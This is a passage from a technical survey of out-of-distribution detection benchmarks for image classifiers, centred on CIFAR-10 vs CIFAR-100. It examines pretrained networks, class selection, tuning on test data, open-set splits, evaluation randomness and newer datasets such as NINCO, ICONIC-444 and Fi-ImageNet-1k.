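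Fort and colleagues suggest that architecture may explain the difference between BiT and the transformers. Attention is an unlikely cause, because in their table MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, beats BiT by ten points, and the best network begins with a ResNet. BiT's training recipe could be responsible instead. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller gap between architectures in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, which compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the common version with 1,000 classes, and they trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10. MSP reached 88.31% on the ResNet and 90.67% on the transformer.

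### Whether higher accuracy brings better detection

Many researchers assume that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting out-of-distribution images. Studies that support this usually compare different architectures or include many weak classifiers, so other factors change along with accuracy.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* removes that confound because its 56 ResNet-50s differ only in training method. The methods are mostly data augmentation, contrastive learning, adversarial training on deliberately perturbed images, and improved training schedules. The study averages the AUROC of 21 detectors over eight OOD sets. It covers only ImageNet and uses no CIFAR images.

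Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most networks in this range were adversarially trained, so the rise partly reflects how adversarial training lowers both accuracy and detection performance. Above 76.19%, the correlation was −0.08. The paper describes this as a decline, but a correlation that size accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, so "no relation" would be a fairer summary of the average.

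Detectors differed more than the average suggests. In the lower accuracy range, MSP improved steeply as accuracy rose, while KNN improved only modestly. In the upper range, performance dropped sharply for ReAct and SCALE, which reshape the network's activations, but barely dropped for the Gram matrix method. The proposed explanation is that strong regularisation, such as MixUp, squeezes the features together and narrows the range of the largest logit, so ID and OOD images overlap more. This agrees with Szyc and colleagues' finding that MixUp hurt energy far more than MSP on CIFAR-10.

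Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, also found that ImageNet models more than ten points more accurate than others often detected OOD inputs no better. Two of their models were large transformers, both pretrained on the full ImageNet collection and fine-tuned on the 1,000-class version, but with different recipes. The maximum logit had an average FPR95 of 29.8% on one and 65.9% on the other. KNN varied less, at 34.3% and 35.9%. In the BiT result on the CIFAR pair, the feature-based score also held up much better than the output-based score.

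### Frozen features in 2025 and 2026

The fine-tuned transformers of 2021 needed CIFAR-10 labels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used neither labels nor fine-tuning. They kept the published weights of their networks unchanged. Most of the networks came from the DINO family, which is pretrained on photographs without labels. They shrank all images to 32×32 pixels before enlarging them to the size the networks expect, so that differences in resolution could not reveal which images were OOD.

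They compared two detectors. One fits a single Gaussian to the features of all CIFAR-10 training images and measures the Mahalanobis distance to its centre, with no separate class means. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features. From it they compute

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

where $s(z)$ estimates the gradient of the log-density at the feature vector $z$. The ratio compares the steepness of the log-density with its curvature. It tends to take similar values for familiar images, so an unusual value counts as evidence that an image is OOD. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 were:

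| Frozen network | Mahalanobis, no labels | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.9% | 75.9% |
| DINO (original), ViT-B | 89.5% | 81.9% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 95.2% | 89.4% |
| DINOv3, ViT-S (small) | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| DINOv3, ViT-B (base) | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| DINOv3, ViT-L (large) | 97.0% | 96.9% |

The large DINOv3 network comes within 1.5 points of the best fine-tuned network of 2021, without having seen a CIFAR label. Older networks still benefit greatly from fine-tuning. The frozen supervised ViT-B reaches 86.9%, against 98.4% for the ViT-B/16 that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned, though their detector also used class labels. With newer features, fine-tuning can make detection worse. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that this happened on three of four OOD sets when DINOv2 was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

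DINOv2 also reverses the usual order of difficulty between near- and far-OOD data. Its Mahalanobis score separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 at 95.2% but from SVHN house numbers at only 82.9%. DINOv3 at the same size follows the usual order, with 92.3% and 99.0%. "Near-OOD" describes how similar two datasets look to a person or a particular classifier, and doesn't guarantee that they will be harder to separate with a given network.

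CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 no longer distinguishes detectors well on networks this strong. The 0.1-point gap on the large DINOv3 network is smaller than the sampling error of a single AUROC at that level, which is about 0.12 points with 10,000 images from each dataset. The scores are also close to the maximum that the overlapping classes allow, and above the rough human estimate of 96%.

Scores near the ceiling don't fully explain why the two detectors converged, because they also converged on a harder test with ImageNet classes. On that test, the average gap between them shrank from 9.3 points on the small DINOv3 network to 3.7 on the base network and 0.5 on the large one, even though the large network scored only about 88%. Other detectors might still differ, since this comparison covers only two. The CIFAR pair still separates networks, with more than ten points between the small and large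 DINOv3.

### Classes that the network has already seen

Pretraining makes it unclear what the benchmark still measures. ImageNet-21k labels its photographs with nouns from WordNet, which also supplied the search terms for the image collection from which both CIFAR datasets were drawn. ImageNet-21k almost certainly contains leopards, wolves, orchids and lamps, so a network pretrained on its labels has already been trained to distinguish leopards from cats. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, only the network's last layer has had no training on the CIFAR-100 classes.

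If that head start explains the high scores, removing the labels from pretraining should lower them. Fort and colleagues tested this on the reverse pair, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned a DINO transformer, pretrained without labels, and compared it with one pretrained with labels, whose fine-tuning they stopped early so that the two had nearly equal accuracy.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-100 accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis |
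|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels (DINO) | 88.95% | 81.25% | 88.78% |
| With labels, stopped early | 88.71% | 88.82% | 93.05% |
| With labels, full fine-tuning | 90.95% | 91.89% | 95.53% |

At equal accuracy, pretraining with labels added 4.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance and 7.6 with MSP, so labels for the supposedly unknown classes probably help. They aren't the only source of the gain, because the result without labels, 88.78%, was above the best earlier result on this pair, about 85%. The check is also incomplete because it removes labels such as "truck" from pretraining but not the photographs of trucks.

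A stricter check would remove the photographs too. *OpenPatch* (2023) ran a check of this kind on a detector for three-dimensional point clouds, removing from its pretraining data every class that matched or was related to a test class. Performance fell slightly, which the paper attributes mostly to the smaller amount of data. This is mildly reassuring, but point clouds are very different from 32×32 photographs. The equivalent check for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 would be to pretrain on ImageNet-21k without the CIFAR-100 classes.

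Miyai and colleagues show that pretraining on the OOD classes can also make detection worse. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10, and tested MSP on two sets of OOD images, CIFAR-100 and held-out photographs from 30 of the ImageNet classes used in pretraining.

| Network | Pretraining | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 88.31% | 95.77% |
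| ResNet-50 | Without labels (MoCo v2) | 84.84% | 69.39% |
| ViT-S | With labels | 90.67% | 98.16% |
| ViT-S | Without labels (DINO) | 86.11% | 80.00% |

Familiar classes were easy to detect after pretraining with labels and hard to detect after pretraining without them. Much as with CIFAR-10 labels, supervised pretraining gathers each ImageNet class into a cluster, usually outside the regions that the new last layer assigns to cats or ships. Self-supervised pretraining spreads the same images out, and some fall inside those regions. To avoid this problem, Miyai and colleagues ignore the last layer and apply KNN directly to the pretrained features. Barkley and colleagues later got strong results from frozen features, which is consistent with this approach.

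Miyai and colleagues do not count CIFAR-100 as familiar to pretrained networks, because its low-resolution images differ from anything in ImageNet. This is a fair description of the pixels but less convincing for the objects, since a network can still apply features it learned from sharp images of leopards to blurry ones. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, as Fort and colleagues did, also adapts the network to tiny images. The high scores of pretrained networks therefore can't be read as evidence that a network detects things absent from its training data.

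### Showing the network examples or names

Fort and colleagues also gave the detector a few labelled CIFAR-100 training images. They kept the fine-tuned hybrid network fixed and trained a new classifier on its features with 110 outputs, ten for CIFAR-10 and a hundred for CIFAR-100. With one image per CIFAR-100 class, each image must be counted 5,000 times to match the 5,000 images in each CIFAR-10 class. The score is the total probability on the ten CIFAR-10 outputs.

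| CIFAR-100 images per class | Network not fine-tuned | Network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Mahalanobis distance) | – | 98.52% |
| 1 | 94.35% | 98.96% |
| 3 | 95.60% | 99.17% |
| 10 | 96.42% | 99.29% |

A single image per class raises the network's score only slightly, from 98.52% to 99.0%. The gain is larger on the reverse pair, where just ten images in all raise it from 96.23% to 98.70%.

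This is also a different task, because the detector learns from the classes it must later flag, and a good score doesn't show that it would flag others. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* tested this kind of transfer with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. A linear classifier fitted on features reached 94.51% when the OOD images for fitting and testing came from the same dataset. On a dataset it had never seen, it reached only 74.70%, below the 80.84% of a detection score that needs no OOD data. The features came from networks trained from scratch, so the drop may be smaller with a strong pretrained network. To find out for this pair, one could show the network images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes and test it on the other 50.

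CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, measures how well an image matches a piece of text. It can classify images given only the class names, with no further training images. Fort and colleagues gave it the ten CIFAR-10 class names and got an AUROC of 89.17% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. When they added the hundred CIFAR-100 names as options and scored each image by the total probability on the ten CIFAR-10 names, the AUROC rose to 94.68%.

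The reverse pair also reaches 94.68%, up from only 69.49% without the extra names. The results match because, with both lists supplied, the calculation uses the same 110 names and the same 20,000 images in either direction, and swapping the roles of the datasets only flips the sign of the score. The task becomes ordinary classification, with no difference between known and unknown classes. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, call prior knowledge of all the OOD class names "an unfair advantage". For the original pair, 89.17% is the fairer CLIP figure, and it is no better than KNN on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

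### Pretrained networks in real use

Deployed systems are pretrained too, since few people who build an image classifier today start from random weights. A detector that benefits from broad pretraining in the test will therefore benefit from it in use. Barkley and colleagues argue that if a system already runs a frozen network, a detector on its features adds almost no computation. On this view, a score of 97% correctly measures a good system.

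The reply holds if the goal is to know whether a pretrained classifier will reject photographs of everyday things outside its list of classes. It doesn't justify using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to test epistemic uncertainty, where the network should be unsure because it lacks knowledge. It also assumes that the inputs the classifier receives in use are as familiar to the pretrained network as CIFAR photographs are.

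Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested that assumption for CLIP with satellite images and close-up photographs of textures as the ID data. Without training on those datasets, CLIP was very poor at detecting near-OOD classes, and a ResNet-18 trained on the texture images did much better. A pretrained network's score on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 is probably a poor guide to its performance on satellite images, industrial parts or medical scans.

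## Choice of OOD classes, tuning data and other datasets

A researcher can make the benchmark easier or harder without touching the network, by changing which foreign classes it contains. The AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so it is also an average over classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so if $A_c$ is the AUROC against class $c$ alone,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c=1}^{100} A_c$$

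A score of 88% could come from all 100 classes scoring 88%, or from 80 classes scoring 98% and 20 scoring 48%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since Winkens and colleagues found that oak trees were easy to detect, while detection of leopards was worse than chance.

Nobody seems to have published $A_c$ for all hundred classes. The closest substitute is a table in *CSI*, which trained a detector on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested it on the other nine. The detector trained on trucks reached 72.3% against automobiles, 96.2% against airplanes and ships, and between 98.3% and 99.5% against the six animals. It averaged 95.5%, and automobiles alone account for two thirds of the shortfall from 100%.

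The nine truck scores have a standard deviation of about nine points. If the CIFAR-100 classes vary as much, choosing ten of them at random would give the test score a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Redrawing 1,000 images from the same ten classes would move the score by only about half a point, based on the random draws of Szyc and colleagues.

On ImageNet, the choice of OOD dataset affects FPR95 more than the choice of images within it. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured FPR95 on 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of their OOD datasets. The standard deviation was 1.4 to 1.8 points across subsets of one dataset and 12.7 to 16.4 points across datasets.

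### Filtering CIFAR-100

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (May 2026) filters CIFAR-100 down to 50 classes, such as flowers, furniture and insects. The score on the full set is the average of the scores on the kept and discarded halves, so a detector that scores 90% on the full set and 85% on the discarded classes would score 95% on the kept ones. The paper doesn't report a result on full CIFAR-100, so the filter's actual effect is unknown.

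Its scores on the filtered set are in fact lower than the usual ones on the full set. KNN gets 84.87%, compared with 89.73% when Canevaro and colleagues tested it on all hundred classes. This is likely because the network classifies only 87.06% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 95% for the OpenOOD networks. Accuracy also differs between the methods in the comparison, from 82% for an evidential network to 95% for a five-network ensemble, so the ranking partly reflects how well each network was trained.

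*Fake It Till You Make It* (2022) instead pairs each CIFAR-10 class with the nearest CIFAR-100 class, using a closeness score based on the confusion log probability. Both selections are reasonable, but the 50 unrelated classes test whether a detector can detect plainly new objects, while the nearest classes test whether it can distinguish similar ones, such as trucks and pickups.

### Class splits in open-set recognition

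Researchers in open-set recognition, a neighbouring field with nearly the same task, often build tests from class splits. In the simplest test, they train a classifier on six CIFAR-10 classes and use the other four as unknowns. Zhang and colleagues trace this practice to *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* by Neal, Olson and colleagues. They say it keeps covariate shift very small, since all the images come from one dataset, but object that so few classes represent real use poorly.

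CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 mix the two CIFAR datasets. As *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) defines them, the known classes are the four CIFAR-10 classes that are not animals (airplane, automobile, ship and truck), and the unknowns are 10 or 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100. Papers in this field describe the difficulty of a test by its openness:

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

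Here $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number of known classes at test time, and $N_{\text{test}}$ is the number of known and unknown classes together.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 split | 6 | 4 | 13.4% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 10 | 100 | 59.2% |
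| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 2.4% |

Openness is a poor predictor of difficulty as measured by AUROC. The pair with the lowest openness, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, is much harder than CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) lists AUROCs for CROSR, an open-set method from 2019, of 88.3% on the CIFAR-10 split, 91.2% on CIFAR+10 and 90.5% on CIFAR+50. The CIFAR-10 split was the hardest of the three despite having the lowest openness, probably because its known and unknown classes can include similar pairs such as cat and dog. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use vehicles as known classes and animals as unknown ones, which are easier to tell apart.

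CIFAR+50 is no harder than CIFAR+10 when measured by AUROC, although *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) mistakenly describes it as harder because it has more unknown classes. CIFAR-100 has exactly 50 animal classes if people count as animals, so CIFAR+50 uses all of them and CIFAR+10 uses a random ten. The average AUROC over many draws of ten must equal the AUROC on all fifty, so adding classes only makes the result steadier.

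The names are also unreliable. *C2AE* (2019) samples its four known classes from CIFAR-10 and doesn't mention leaving out animals. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) uses all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and draws the unknowns from the whole of CIFAR-100, which lowers the openness of CIFAR+10 from 33.3% to 18.4%. *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls the full CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 test "CI 10+". A reader who compares scores across these papers by name alone could be comparing three different tasks.

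### A thousand class splits

There are 210 ways to choose the four unknown classes in the CIFAR-10 split, and about ten billion ways to choose the ten animal classes in CIFAR+10. Papers usually average over five or fewer random choices. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) tested whether five are enough.

They first separated the effect of the classes from that of the seed. For each of five splits of the MNIST digits, they trained 100 networks with different seeds and scored them with MSP. The AUROC differed between splits but also varied a lot between seeds within one split.

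In the main experiment, Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations on each dataset of colour images, including both CIFAR datasets. For each simulation, they drew new known and unknown classes, trained a ResNet-18 and applied five methods: MSP, temperature scaling, ODIN, OpenMax (which adds an "other" class to the outputs) and Monte Carlo dropout (which averages predictions over random deletions of features). They then imitated a typical paper by drawing five results per method from the pool and declaring the method with the highest average the winner. They repeated this 10,000 times.

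ODIN, temperature scaling and OpenMax shared the wins on every dataset and metric, with ODIN usually ahead. Under a reliable protocol, the same method would nearly always win. On Tiny ImageNet, with AUPR as the metric and OOD as the positive class, each of the five methods, including the baseline, had more than a 15% chance of winning.

Suppose one method is truly a point better than another, and each has a standard deviation of four points across simulations. With five independent runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the worse method comes out ahead about one time in three.

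Kirchheim and colleagues also counted the simulations needed before a Welch's t-test found a significant difference between two methods. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairings, and even 1,000 were not enough for several others. The test treats the two sets of runs as independent, so it overstates the number needed for methods that can score the same networks. ODIN includes temperature scaling as one of its steps, and the three frequent winners may be close to equal in quality. If so, a random winner does little harm unless a paper presents it as an improvement.

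Kirchheim and colleagues studied class splits and did not test CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. That pair avoids the random choice of classes, since everyone uses the same hundred. But fixing the classes only hides the dependence on class choice, because a detector that happens to suit these hundred will score best every time.

They also found that held-out classes are not always the hardest to detect. For networks trained on part of CIFAR-100, MSP detected SVHN better than the held-out classes, but tended to detect pure random noise worse than those classes.

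### Tuning on the test images

Many detectors have settings that researchers must choose. ODIN has a temperature and a step size for the small change it makes to each image. The full Mahalanobis detector has a weight for each layer of the network. If a researcher picks the values that give the best AUROC on the test images, the reported score depends on information that a deployed detector would not have.

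Zhang and colleagues name four works that used test samples this way: ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, *Generalized ODIN* and OpenGAN, which trains a network to separate real ID images from outliers. *Generalized ODIN* is a doubtful case, because Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues cite it as a precedent for tuning without OOD data. Both descriptions would be true if the method was tuned only on ID test images.

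The Mahalanobis weights are the clearest example, because fitting them on OOD samples amounts to training a small classifier on the kind of image it must later detect. This step may account for some of the large gain Lee and colleagues reported for the full detector on SVHN.

OpenOOD v1.5 separates the data into disjoint parts:

- To tune on familiar images, it uses the 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that it holds out.
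- To tune on foreign images, it sets aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in any OOD test set.
- For methods that train on outliers, it supplies 597 ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues started from the 800 classes outside Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet to remove 203 related to the CIFAR classes.

The software tries each setting on the validation images, keeps the one with the highest AUROC, and runs the test once. It also uses the validation images to choose the training checkpoint. The first version of OpenOOD lacked some of these safeguards, and its outlier training classes overlapped with its OOD test classes.

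Under the new rules, ODIN trails MSP even on the far-OOD sets, averaging 87.96% against 90.73%. In the older published figures for SVHN, it led MSP by almost seven points. Stricter tuning is one possible reason for the reversal, but the test sets and networks also changed.

The 20 validation classes come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the near-OOD test sets, so the chosen settings may suit its images better than those of CIFAR-100. The validation set is also small. With 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 OOD images, an AUROC of 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparing settings on the same images cancels much of that error, but the choice between two nearly equal settings will still be partly random.

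The rules also cannot prevent people from choosing methods by their test scores. *Don't Collapse Your Features* compares four versions of its detector on SVHN, the filtered CIFAR-100 and noise, picks the best, and presents those same scores as its main result. On the filtered CIFAR-100, the best version scored 90.79% and the default version 89.55%, each with a single seed. Five seeds of the default version gave a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the gain may be real, but its size is probably exaggerated.

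### Sixteen dataset pairs

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested whether any one detector is best across all dataset pairs. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and took each network's OOD images from the other six datasets in a pool of seven that includes those three. They excluded pairs with overlapping classes, which left 16. They ran the experiments with all the training images and with a tenth of them, and with and without OOD samples for tuning. The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs one method had a higher AUROC than another.

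| Comparison | All data, no OOD tuning | All data, OOD tuning | 10% of data, no OOD tuning | 10% of data, OOD tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 11 | 3 | 6 |

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that no method is inherently better than the others. Their title slightly overstates the results in the first column, where ODIN and Mahalanobis distance each beat MSP on 14 of 16 pairs. The other columns support their conclusion better. With a tenth of the data, Mahalanobis distance beats ODIN on three pairs instead of 12, probably because estimating its covariance matrix takes many images.

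Two artificial 2D datasets show why the ranking of methods can change. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the training points and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier is very confident there, so MSP gets an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray training points, and MSP gets 100% while the distance score gets 32.5%. Each method relies on an assumption about where OOD points fall, so a better implementation would not fix these failures.

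Detectors' performance also varies between OOD sets on the same network. Park and colleagues report that, for a CIFAR-10 classifier, Mahalanobis distance reaches 83.59% on CIFAR-100, 84.90% on scene photographs, 91.18% on SVHN and 92.69% on textures.

### From CIFAR to ImageNet

The largest reversal in OpenOOD v1.5 involves KNN and ASH. ASH simplifies and rescales the activations in the network's last hidden layer before computing the energy score. The table gives near-OOD averages for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

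| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.64% | 81.57% | 71.10% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% | 82.57% | 76.99% |
| MSP | 88.03% | 83.34% | 76.02% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 82.50% | 75.89% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 81.87% | 77.38% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 82.38% | 78.17% |

KNN ranks first of the 20 post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10 but 15th of the 19 with a result on ImageNet-1K. ASH ranks 16th on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-1K. Across those 19 detectors, the rank correlation between the two datasets is only 0.28, so a detector's rank on CIFAR-10 predicts little about its rank on ImageNet-1K.

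The larger network is not the main cause, because most of the change in the gap between KNN and ASH appears without it. With the same architecture, KNN leads ASH by 15.4 points on CIFAR-10 and trails it by 0.8 on ImageNet-200. Image size, the number of classes and the OOD sets all differ between the two benchmarks, so this comparison doesn't show which of them matters.

Researchers also develop methods on the same datasets they later report results on. Krumpl and colleagues point out that techniques such as ASH were often designed and validated on ImageNet. *OODD* (2025) describes the reverse problem, in which methods developed on CIFAR struggle with ImageNet's many classes. Both patterns would produce the results in the table above even if every paper followed the tuning rules.

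An average over a group of OOD datasets can also hide one on which a method does worse than its baseline. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* combines MSP with information about class centroids. Under the OpenOOD protocol, the combination improves on MSP for every CIFAR pairing except CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it does much better than MSP on far-OOD sets, especially textures, but consistently does worse on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set.

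### Newer tests

Several newer benchmarks address weaknesses of the CIFAR pair. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which grades unknown classes by how much they differ from the known ones and is the source of SSB-hard. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) uses the ImageNet class hierarchy for the same purpose. One of its tests treats all kinds of dog as known, and another divides the hunting dogs between known classes and negative examples. The paper argues that tests with about ten known classes don't show whether a method can handle more.

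OpenOOD v1.5 adds a "full-spectrum" test, which mixes blurred pictures, drawings and a fresh sample of the known classes into the ID images. A good detector should accept all of these. CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 has almost no such covariate shift, so it cannot show whether a detector rejects unusual pictures of known classes such as cats.

Larger tests need more compute. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times on CIFAR but used one network per architecture for the post-hoc methods on ImageNet-1K. They could not run some training methods on ImageNet-1K, and they left out outlier exposure because they could not easily find outliers that don't overlap with the test classes. CIFAR remains the practical choice for repeated experiments on methods that change training.

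NINCO is a near-OOD set for ImageNet whose creators inspected every image to exclude those that show an ImageNet class. This limits its size to 5,879 images in 64 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues add that its images come from outside the ImageNet collection, so a detector could exploit differences in the source. The CIFAR datasets largely avoid this problem because they share an origin.

ICONIC-444, released in January 2026, has 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small object, mostly food, photographed as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. Krumpl and colleagues obtained each class separately and cleaned the machine between recordings. They checked 63,936 images and found 25 with unexpected contents. The dataset has four classification tasks, ranging from seven classes of almond to 324 classes of food. The out-of-distribution images range from other foods to glass, cigarette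 butts and unrelated photographs.

The dataset is large enough for a stricter metric, the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 99% of in-distribution images. The best detector, which uses Gram matrices, accepted 54.59% of near-OOD images at this threshold and had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.13%, against 79.90% for MSP. In OpenOOD v1.5, the same method has an average near-OOD AUROC of 58.66% on CIFAR-10, almost the worst result.

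Krumpl and colleagues attribute the success of feature-based detectors to the uniform images in ICONIC-444, which produce tidy feature clusters. Part of the gap may also come from the code, since they used a modified version of the Gram matrix method. Every object in the dataset appears alone against a blue background, so the results may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

Fi-ImageNet-1k, from September 2026, takes its out-of-distribution images from ImageNet itself. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a label. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two people examine each of these, with a third joining to settle disagreements. They found that 962 did show an ImageNet class, could not decide on 980, and kept the remaining 655, which show 522 different things outside the thousand classes. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet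 labels as an electric ray. The fox labelled "cat" in the CIFAR-10 test set is the same kind of error.

With EVA02-L, a large pretrained network, and the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, the FPR95 is 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 16.9% on NINCO. By AUROC, Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard but slightly easier than IN1k-OOD, an older, uncleaned set (84.2% versus 83.3%).

The in-distribution and OOD images went through the same collection process, so a detector can't tell them apart by source. But the OOD images are in the set because people had once mistaken them for ImageNet classes, so they are unusually confusing. The ImageNet training images went through a similar process and probably contain similar errors. If so, a network may accept a Denison barb as an electric ray because it learned to from mislabeled training images. The sample is also small, at 655 images, so the 95% confidence interval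 for an FPR95 extends up to 3.9 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish results on this dataset from those on NINCO, but not to rank detectors a point or two apart.
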